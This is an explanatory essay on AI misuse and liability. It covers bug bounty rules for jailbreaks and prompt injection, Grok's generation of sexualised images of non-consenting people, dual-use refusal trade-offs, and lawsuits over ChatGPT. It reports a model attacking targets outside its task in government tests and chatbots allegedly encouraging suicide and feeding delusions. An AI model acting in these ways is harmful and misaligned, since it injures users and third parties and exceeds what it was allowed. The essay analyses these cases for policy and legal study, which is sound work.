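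Still, an argument in this form is much more useful than a bare statement that testers spent 1,736 hours. A critic can dispute the three months or the number of attempts and see how the conclusion changes. The calculation also shows what the developer would have to do if a jailbreak appeared.

### What outside testers may report

Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting certain kinds of flaw, and they have to define in their rules what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes Google's programme, launched in October 2025. The other rules in the table come from Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems, the safety programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, and Anthropic's policy of May 2026.

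| Company | What counts as a vulnerability | What the company handles as a content problem |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without approval | Jailbreaks and other problems with output, which users can report inside the product |
| Microsoft | Prompt injections that steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf | Harmful output, which is in or out of scope but gets no severity rating |
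| OpenAI | Text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time and causes a harmful action or a data leak | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns about certain harms |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and made-up answers, which people can report by email |

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay for reports of attacks in which an outsider uses the AI system against another user. SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes prompt injection, but an injection that leaks a victim's data seems to qualify because of the leak. Microsoft similarly grades prompt injections by their results. It rates a flaw "critical" if it exposes another user's data without a click, as EchoLeak did, and "important" if it needs one or more clicks.

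In 2024, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

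The second and third reasons are convincing. A company that paid for every new wording could keep paying indefinitely without making its model much safer. The first is weaker, because the person who gets hurt may not be a user. If the hospital's malicious staff member jailbreaks the assistant to justify a harmful dose, only his own session is affected, but the patient may die. The rules for Microsoft's Copilot bounty have a similar gap, since they exclude prompt injections with no security impact on "users other than the attacker".

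Google also pointed out that a language model can give different answers to the same input. When Google's staff can't reproduce a reported failure, they don't know whether the report is wrong or the failure happens once in a hundred tries. They would have to repeat the test about 300 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that rare at least once.

Flaws that meet OpenAI's 50 percent threshold are much easier to find, since five tries have a 97 percent chance of exposing one that works half the time. But attackers don't need a flaw to work that often. Suppose text planted in a letter makes the hospital's assistant suggest an overdose one time in ten. A report of that flaw might not meet OpenAI's threshold, yet someone who sent ten such letters would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

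Some weaknesses count as neither vulnerabilities nor content problems because the company has decided to accept them. For example, Microsoft does not treat it as a vulnerability when someone extracts a service's system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. A hospital deploying such a service should therefore keep passwords and patients' names out of those instructions.

Anthropic accepts a more serious risk in Claude Code. Users can switch on a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic's policy makes this "the responsibility of the user" who turned the mode on. That is fair to an expert who understands the risk, but designers should foresee that people who have to approve dozens of edits a day will look for a way to switch off the questions.

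Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give a more general reason for accepting some risks. Security flaws need fixing, but the potential for abuse is often part of a useful feature, so the company should keep the feature and limit abuse at scale. This is sensible, though it also lets a company describe a problem as a feature when it would be expensive to fix.

Companies may also exclude a weakness from rewards while they work on it. Microsoft usually doesn't pay for reports of patterns in Microsoft 365 Copilot if it is already investigating broad mitigations for them. This avoids paying many people for the same discovery, but it gives outsiders less reason to check whether the pattern is still dangerous.

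### Paying for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks in biology, where one success could do great harm, but they choose who takes part. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to all five of its questions without setting off the company's moderation. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July 2026 and raised the reward to $50,000.

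These rules avoid most of Google's objections. The impact is clear because the company chose the questions, and nobody can win with an endless series of small variations. The size of the reward may matter too. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000, so someone selling a universal jailbreak could get more from either company than from the novice.

Secrecy is a drawback. Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. There is good reason for this when the jailbreak unlocks information about biological weapons, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how many attacks succeeded and how quickly it fixed them. Google's slogan for its own programmes in 2024 was "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google asks for reasonable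 notice before anyone publishes.

Smaller companies often have no clear rules. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36 percent of 264 companies had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 percent explicitly addressed AI security. If the hospital bought its assistant from a company outside that 18 percent, a nurse who noticed a strange instruction in a chart might have nobody to report it to.

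### When release adds more testers

Users of a popular product quickly do more testing than the developer could pay testers to do. If a million people each spend one minute trying to get round a safeguard, they will put in almost 17,000 hours, nearly ten times what Anthropic's testers spent on the final version of its classifiers. Most of them will be amateurs, but some will be experts, and they can all copy the first method that works.

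Tests before release are still the best way to find out whether a safeguard fails quickly, and to compare one design with another. They should also check whether the developer can notice attacks. For example, one of the stated aims of Anthropic's jailbreak programme is to test whether the company's monitoring detects the testers.

Some misuse only becomes visible after deployment. A red team can split a break-in into innocent-looking tasks, as the GTG-1002 group did, but it can't know how many real customers will send similar tasks for honest reasons. The developer needs that information to set an alarm that doesn't constantly flag those customers.

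The developer also has to keep repeating its tests, because old results may no longer apply after it updates the model or a customer connects the model to email. Clymer and colleagues have their imaginary developer search the internet for new jailbreaks, buy them on black markets, and update its safeguards every 24 hours.

This works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. If the developer has published the model's parameters, other people can run copies that it can't see, update or switch off. Monitoring also comes too late when the harm happens before the developer can respond. In both cases the developer has to decide before release whether it can accept the harm if the safeguards fail, because it may not be able to correct the decision later.

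## What must a provider prevent when the system does what its user asks?

Red teams look for ways past a safeguard, but people who wanted sexualised pictures of strangers in December 2025 hardly needed one. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs to undress people when users asked, and nobody broke into it or tricked it. Similarly, the hospital's malicious staff member could ask an ordinary question about a dose and get a correct answer that he intends to use to harm a patient.

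The two cases differ in what the provider could have known. A request to undress a stranger is clearly harmful, and honest users lose nothing if the provider blocks it. Any nurse might ask the question about the dose, and an assistant that refused to answer it would be useless.

### An edit button under every photograph

Grok has its own website and app and is also built into Musk's social network, X. Anyone on X can mention Grok's account in a reply to another user's post, and Grok replies publicly. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to the website in August 2025, and by December users were increasingly asking the account on X to undress people.

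X then added a button that let users edit any picture on the platform. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* dates this to just before Christmas, and Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* to 29 December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and the number of such images rose sharply.

Placing Grok inside X made abuse much easier. With an ordinary image generator, a user has to find a photograph, upload it, and decide whether to publish the result. On X, the photographs were already there and Grok published its replies automatically. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 95 percent of mentions of Grok came in replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. Many people mention Grok for innocent reasons, such as checking a fact, but X had a record of who had posted each photograph and who was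 asking to change it.

### Counting the images

Bouchaud, who works for the European non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images on 2 January that Grok had made since 25 December for about 8,500 users. He didn't filter them by content, and he used Google's Gemini model to classify them. In 53 percent, someone wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 percent of those people were women. Two percent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Most of these weren't sexualised, but a manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. Bouchaud doesn't claim that the collection is exhaustive, so these shares can't be assumed to hold for everything Grok produced.

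The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did estimate a total. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and according to Red Hot Cyber it classified them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which gives a total of

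$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies about 23,000 overall.

With a random sample this big, chance would rarely shift the first total by more than 30,000 either way. The estimate for children could be off by about a fifth, because it depends on only 101 images. The definition of "sexualised" affects the totals more than either of these sampling errors. The New York Times (2026) used a more conservative count, limited to images of women, and found 1.8 million, or 41 percent of posts.

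None of these figures measures consent, since a classifier can't tell from a picture whether the woman in it asked for it herself. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The sample doesn't support a claim that strong, because the number is an estimate, not a minimum, and a sexualised image of a child doesn't always meet the legal definition. But even a tenth of that number would be terrible for a feature that was two weeks old.

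### Blaming users, then charging them

On 3 January Musk wrote that X would treat people who made illegal content with Grok just like people who uploaded it. That is a fair way to assign blame, but xAI supplied the pictures that Grok's users asked for, whereas someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it. The threat of punishment also deters only people who expect to be caught, and it doesn't help a woman whose colleagues have already seen such an image of her.

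On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users had accounted for 22 percent of the images before the change and, according to AI Forensics, accounted for virtually all of them afterwards. Payment makes a user easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the person in the photo agreed. People who had used the free version for harmless edits, such as brightening a holiday picture, also lost it.

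A few days later X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. X could prevent most of these images within a couple of weeks once it tried, so it is hard to argue that prevention was impossible or prohibitively expensive in December.

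The fix had large gaps. Grok's own website could still produce far more explicit material than the account on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, Reuters reported that Grok still sexualised people when users said outright that those people had not consented.

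### Two investigations, no decision yet

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, protected people from it, and taken it down quickly.

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February why it couldn't also investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. The Act broadly covers search engines, publishers of pornography, and services where users share content with each other. A picture a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users can see it. Ofcom could pursue Grok's pictures on X mainly because X had chosen to publish them.

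On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties about illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It stopped examining whether X protected children from pornography, because X had fixed a flaw in its age checks, and it made no finding on that question. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it will publish a provisional decision and let X respond. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It promised another update before the end of the year.

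The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The case was still pending in early December.

Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that a platform shouldn't be able to leave an integrated service out of its own assessment. She also doubts whether Europe needs new rules when it hasn't enforced the ones it has.

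She is right that the reports should have covered Grok. But AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act doesn't currently cover Grok's website and app. Even perfect enforcement against X would not have reached the more explicit service, which is a reasonable argument for a rule that applies to the AI system itself.

### What the European ban covers

That rule began to apply on 2 December 2026. It forbids companies to sell or supply an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also forbids people to use a system to make such material, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

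Under its foreseeability test, this ban covers some general systems as well as the "nudification apps" that the press often names it after. A general system is covered if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can get such material from it without significant technical modification. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that the law firm Taylor Wessing thinks everyday image generators could be covered. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that work to get abuse material removed, stresses that the rules don't ban all image generators. A general system with good safeguards stays legal, even if somebody occasionally gets past them. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) says safeguards can include safe prompt design and abuse detection.

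Grok in late December would easily have met part of this test, because simple requests repeatedly worked. It is less clear how many of its images would have counted, since many showed people in bikinis or underwear and the ban is about intimate parts and explicit activity. AI Forensics complained in January that laws tend to focus on sexually explicit images, when an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab can also be abusive. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so it may become clearer which images are covered.

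The ban has another gap for models whose parameters anyone can download. If a user has to retrain such a model before it makes these images, the original developer could call this a significant technical modification. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, wanted the ban to cover misuse of these models and "gateway" sites that link to the tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes.

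National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). INHOPE notes a limited defence for authorised testing involving child abuse material, which matters because developers need a lawful way to check whether their safeguards work.

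The alternative to prevention is quick removal. In November Ofcom proposed that services take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. That would help victims, but at the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have made more than half a million further sexualised images in that time.

### When honest and hostile requests look alike

Most requests that worry AI companies are less clear-cut than the ones the ban covers. They are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer can help someone do good or harm. For example, the hospital's network administrator may ask how an intruder could get into her systems.

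Suppose a share $p$ of such requests comes from people who mean harm. Let $h$ be the average extra harm from answering one of them, beyond what the person could have done anyway, and $b$ the average benefit of answering an honest one. Refusing everybody is worthwhile only if

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,b$$

For sexual images of people who haven't consented, $b$ is about zero, so a provider should refuse even if it thinks most users are harmless. For the network question, suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile and each answer to an honest user is worth $100. Refusing everybody makes sense only if each answer to a hostile user does more than about $100,000 of extra harm. Help with breaking into a hospital's network could easily do that much harm, but general advice about passwords almost certainly couldn't.

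The provider has to guess all three numbers. It may also consider helping an attacker much worse than refusing a defender, because news outlets report successful attacks but not defenders who gave up after a refusal.

### What a model can't see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that developers wrongly focus most of their efforts to prevent misuse on the model itself. They use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be sent as marketing or as phishing, because the text can be identical and the attacker can add the link afterwards.

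Whether an answer is dangerous therefore depends on facts the model doesn't have. A developer can make the model refuse more requests, but it will then refuse many honest marketers, while an attacker can reword his request. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things, and they conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. For example, email services can scan for malicious links, and browsers can warn people before they open one.

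This argument works very well for phishing but much less well for Grok, where the request itself usually revealed the problem. When a user wrote that the person in the picture hadn't consented, the model had all the context it needed.

Someone can accept that safety isn't a property of a model and still expect a great deal from the company that runs it, because the company has much more information than the model receives. X could compare the account asking for an edit with the account that posted the photograph. Anthropic could look across the many small tasks that the GTG-1002 group sent to separate copies of Claude.

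The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that sometimes only the provider can act in time. An email service can stop a phishing message before it reaches the victim. With Grok, no third party could step in to protect the women in the photographs, because X published the images at once. Software break-ins fall between these two cases. The owner of a network can repair a flaw, but a hospital with old equipment may need weeks to do so, while an attacker with a capable model may need only hours to exploit it.

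### What each restriction costs honest users

A provider that decides to act has several tools, and they burden different people.

| Measure | What honest users lose | How an attacker may get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Anyone with a legitimate reason loses the answer, and specialists lose the most | Rewording the request or splitting it up |
| Identity checks | Everyone gives up time and some privacy, and people without the right documents may be shut out | Using a stolen or borrowed identity |
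| Tiered access | People outside the approved group get a weaker product or have to wait | Taking over an approved account, or working for an approved organisation |
| Monitoring | Everyone loses some privacy, and the provider wrongly suspends a few people | Finishing before the provider notices, or spreading the work over many accounts |

Refusal is the simplest of these and needs no personal data, so it is the obvious choice when answering has almost no benefit. As the benefit rises, an identity check becomes easier to justify. The GTG-1002 operators said they worked for legitimate security firms, and checking their employer would have made that lie harder to tell. But the same check could exclude a student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a journalist with good reason to stay anonymous.

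Monitoring doesn't affect most people until software flags something, so the burden on users depends on how accurate the software is and what happens after a flag. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes one such system. When OpenAI's software flags an attempt to get abusive material involving children, ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning that directs the user to specialist support, and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account and a report to the police.

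Starting with a short suspension is sensible. The software might mistakenly flag a survivor who describes her own abuse, and she can recover from a day without access much more easily than from a police report. Better software also reduces the harm from false flags. OpenAI says its new image classifier cut the number of pictures that people had to review by 48 percent while finding roughly as many abusive ones. That would make each flag about twice as likely to be right, and reviewers would look at fewer innocent people's photos.

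### Who gets the full version of GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of tiered access to a high-risk model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

The version of Astra for ordinary customers refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards for cyber work through a programme called Daybreak.

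The earlier inequality helps to explain why OpenAI might do this. Separating approved users from the public makes it easier to justify both helping the experts and refusing the public's advanced requests. Suppose answering an honest request is still worth $100, and vetting leaves only one hostile request in 100,000 among approved users. Refusing those users would make sense only if answering a hostile request did about $10 million of extra harm. Once many of the honest experts have moved to the approved group, a larger share of the public's advanced requests will be hostile. If that share is one in 100, refusing makes sense at about $10,000 of extra harm.

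Such a programme disadvantages defenders whom OpenAI hasn't approved. A large bank can probably get its security team approved. The hospital's administrator may be the only person who looks after its network, with no time to apply and no reputation in the field, though her systems may need the help more. If OpenAI approves only well-known organisations, it will mostly strengthen those that already had good defences. It could reduce this problem by letting small hospitals apply through a security firm or public agency it has already vetted.

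Vetting users also doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated tests of a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An honest defender with full access could therefore harm a third party by accident, so she would need limits on what the model can reach as well as permission to use it.

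The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that letting trusted defenders use Astra first gives them time to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. That advantage shrinks as other companies release comparable models, especially ones that anyone can download. The excluded defenders would then be going without help that attackers could get elsewhere, and OpenAI would have much less reason to keep refusing them.

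## Who is liable when the user broke the rules?

Even if a provider vets its users and restricts what its system does, some people will still use the system to hurt themselves or others. When the victims or their families sue, the provider can argue that the user broke its rules. Makers of machines and cars have made this argument in court for decades. It tends to fail if the company should have expected people to break the rules, and judges are only beginning to work out what a chatbot company should expect.

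### What an injured person has to prove

Most of the chatbot lawsuits are American and rely on tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those who wrongly harmed them. A patient who got ten times the right dose would have three main ways to sue the company that sold the hospital its AI assistant.

She could claim the assistant has a design defect, meaning it is too dangerous even when it works as its makers planned. California courts use two tests. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the danger in its design outweighs the benefits. This is a strict liability claim, so she wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

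She could also claim a failure to warn, if the company didn't tell users about a danger that it knew of or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Or she could sue for negligence, in which case she would have to show that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury.

The company's mildest defence is shared fault, which limits what it pays to its share of the blame. Many states let the jury assign some of the blame to people other than the injured person, which is why Tesla owed only 33 percent of the compensation in the Benavides case.

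Misuse can defeat a claim completely, but the standard is high. Under California's model jury instructions, the company must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. The company can also argue that someone else's act came between its mistake and the injury and broke the chain of causation. A crime often breaks the chain, but not if the risk of that crime is the reason the company should have been careful. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room would have difficulty avoiding liability for a theft by blaming the thief.

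Foreseeability therefore matters at almost every stage. Anyone could predict that a hurried nurse will sometimes paste in the wrong chart, so the company can't call that mistake extraordinary. It also had good reason to design against the mistake or at least warn about it. The company need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the details. But the patient must still prove that the assistant's design caused her overdose, and showing that the nurse's mistake was predictable isn't enough.

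### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims include design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, the parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

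The parents also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards. ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, in May 2024, days before it launched the model GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation and let users feel heard. The parents say OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025, while ChatGPT still flatly refused some requests on copyright grounds.

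The comparison with copyright suggests that OpenAI had a safer design available. According to a defence-side legal analysis on Mondaq, design claims like this one will probably depend more on evidence of feasible alternatives than on general complaints about products that keep people talking. An outright refusal was clearly feasible, but it is harder to say whether it would have been safer, because some people in distress may stop looking for help if a chatbot turns them away.

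In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death. It argued that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event, Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). It pointed out that its terms prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth.

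The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

Defendants in American courts usually list every defence they might want, because they can lose one they leave out. So the long list of kinds of misuse may be a poor guide to which arguments OpenAI would emphasise at trial. "Unforeseeable use" looks like the weakest of them, because a company that bans a use in its terms and runs software to detect it has foreseen that use.

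OpenAI has better arguments about causation. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told ChatGPT that people ignored his requests for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) complained that the family had quoted selectively from his chats.

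The figures of 100 referrals and 377 flags can both be accurate. A jury might decide that the referrals worked as well as a chatbot's safeguard can. It might also conclude that the software had repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation continued.

### Twelve cases, then more

In November 2025, lawyers for several families asked California's courts to handle their cases together. In February 2026, the San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, including Raine, as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises the eight cases in the original request. Five of those eight are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

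Four of the eight use a theory called negligence per se, under which breaking a law meant to protect people can count as carelessness. They rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The theory would spare the families from arguing about how careful a chatbot company has to be, but "deliberately" will be difficult to apply to software.

Coordination lets one judge manage questions that the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but it doesn't mean that the claims are sound. Strict liability generally covers products and not services, and OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the families could lose their strict-liability claims and have to prove negligence. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that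 they expected to join the coordinated cases.

An earlier case might have resolved some of this. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-play service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific features of its design, while the analysis on Mondaq says that question is still open. Both accounts make some sense, since the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

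### When the victim never used the chatbot

When a user injures himself, the company can try to blame him or say that he accepted its terms. Neither defence is available when the user attacks a stranger, but the company can then argue that the user's crime came between the chatbot and the injury.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded six others. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026. The family alleges that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it helped him plan the attack and encouraged his delusions. Ikner had pleaded not guilty when CNN reported the claims (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

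OpenAI's point about public sources is about causation. If Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine, ChatGPT's answers may have made no difference. That is a fair reply to the claim that ChatGPT supplied information, but not to the separate claim that thousands of messages fed a man's delusions.

In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. In October, OpenAI filed another motion, covering three suits. It argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports. After the families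 and survivors amended their claims, OpenAI moved in late November to dismiss the amended claims too.

The argument that OpenAI could not have known about the plan is strongest against the claim that it should have warned someone. It is weaker against a claim of defective design, which requires only that OpenAI could have foreseen, in general, that violent, deluded people would use ChatGPT.

One set of conversations can also lead to both kinds of lawsuit. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate and his are suing OpenAI separately, and both allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's. Legal Newsline reports that the judge refused in April 2026, reasoning that a court could find that the chatbot's design caused one death without settling whether it caused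 the other. He did not rule on OpenAI's liability for either death.

### What the provider knew

OpenAI says it could not have known about the Florida plan. A woman using the name Jane Doe alleges, in a suit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, that OpenAI knew a lot about the man who was stalking her.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* describes the plaintiff's claims. In August 2025, she alleges, OpenAI's software flagged her former boyfriend for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and shut down his account. A human reviewer restored it the next day, although his chats named people he was targeting. In November she identified him to OpenAI in writing and said he was using ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling"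 but, she says, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026.

One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, the theory people use against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. It suits her allegations well because OpenAI could cut off the man's access at any time, while someone who sells a kitchen knife can't take it back.

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, when it decided in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A company that runs a chatbot has a much looser relationship with its users, even if some of them confide in the chatbot as they would in a therapist.

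The number of users is another reason for caution. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts it at more than 900 million a week. If software flagged 0.01 percent of them, that would be 90,000 people a week, most of whom would probably never hurt anyone. A duty to report them all would overwhelm the police and expose many private conversations.

Doe's allegations raise this problem much less. A named victim had written in about a named user whom the software had already flagged, and suspending an account does much less damage than sending the police to someone's home. The Tumbler Ridge case, in Canada, is less clear. OpenAI's staff flagged an account internally but did not alert the authorities, and in February 2026 the account's user killed eight people. Altman apologised in April, and seven families sued. To judge whether OpenAI was careless, a court would need to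 know what the staff saw and how often similar conversations are not followed by violence.

If a company's duty begins only once it knows of a danger, the company can also benefit from not looking. Without software to flag dangerous conversations, OpenAI could more easily say that it knew nothing. In negligence cases, courts address this by considering what a company should have known as well as what it did know. That helps only if a court can tell how much monitoring a reasonable company would do.

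### Suing over the promise of safety

State governments have avoided some of these difficulties by suing over what OpenAI said about the safety of its products. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Texas has also sued, under its law against deceptive trade practices.

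A state that alleges deception generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so blaming the user helps OpenAI much less. But these suits mostly penalize companies for failing to deliver what they promised, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making anything safer.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If agents break into a company's systems during a test, the developer can't escape liability by saying that the agents acted on their own.

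Under AB 316, a developer may still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, or arguing that somebody else was at fault. The law would therefore do little for a family in the Raines' position, because OpenAI blamed the user and not the AI.

### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into their own laws.

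Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the Directive's introduction, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. The court must also consider the safety requirements that apply to the product, including cybersecurity requirements where they matter for safety.

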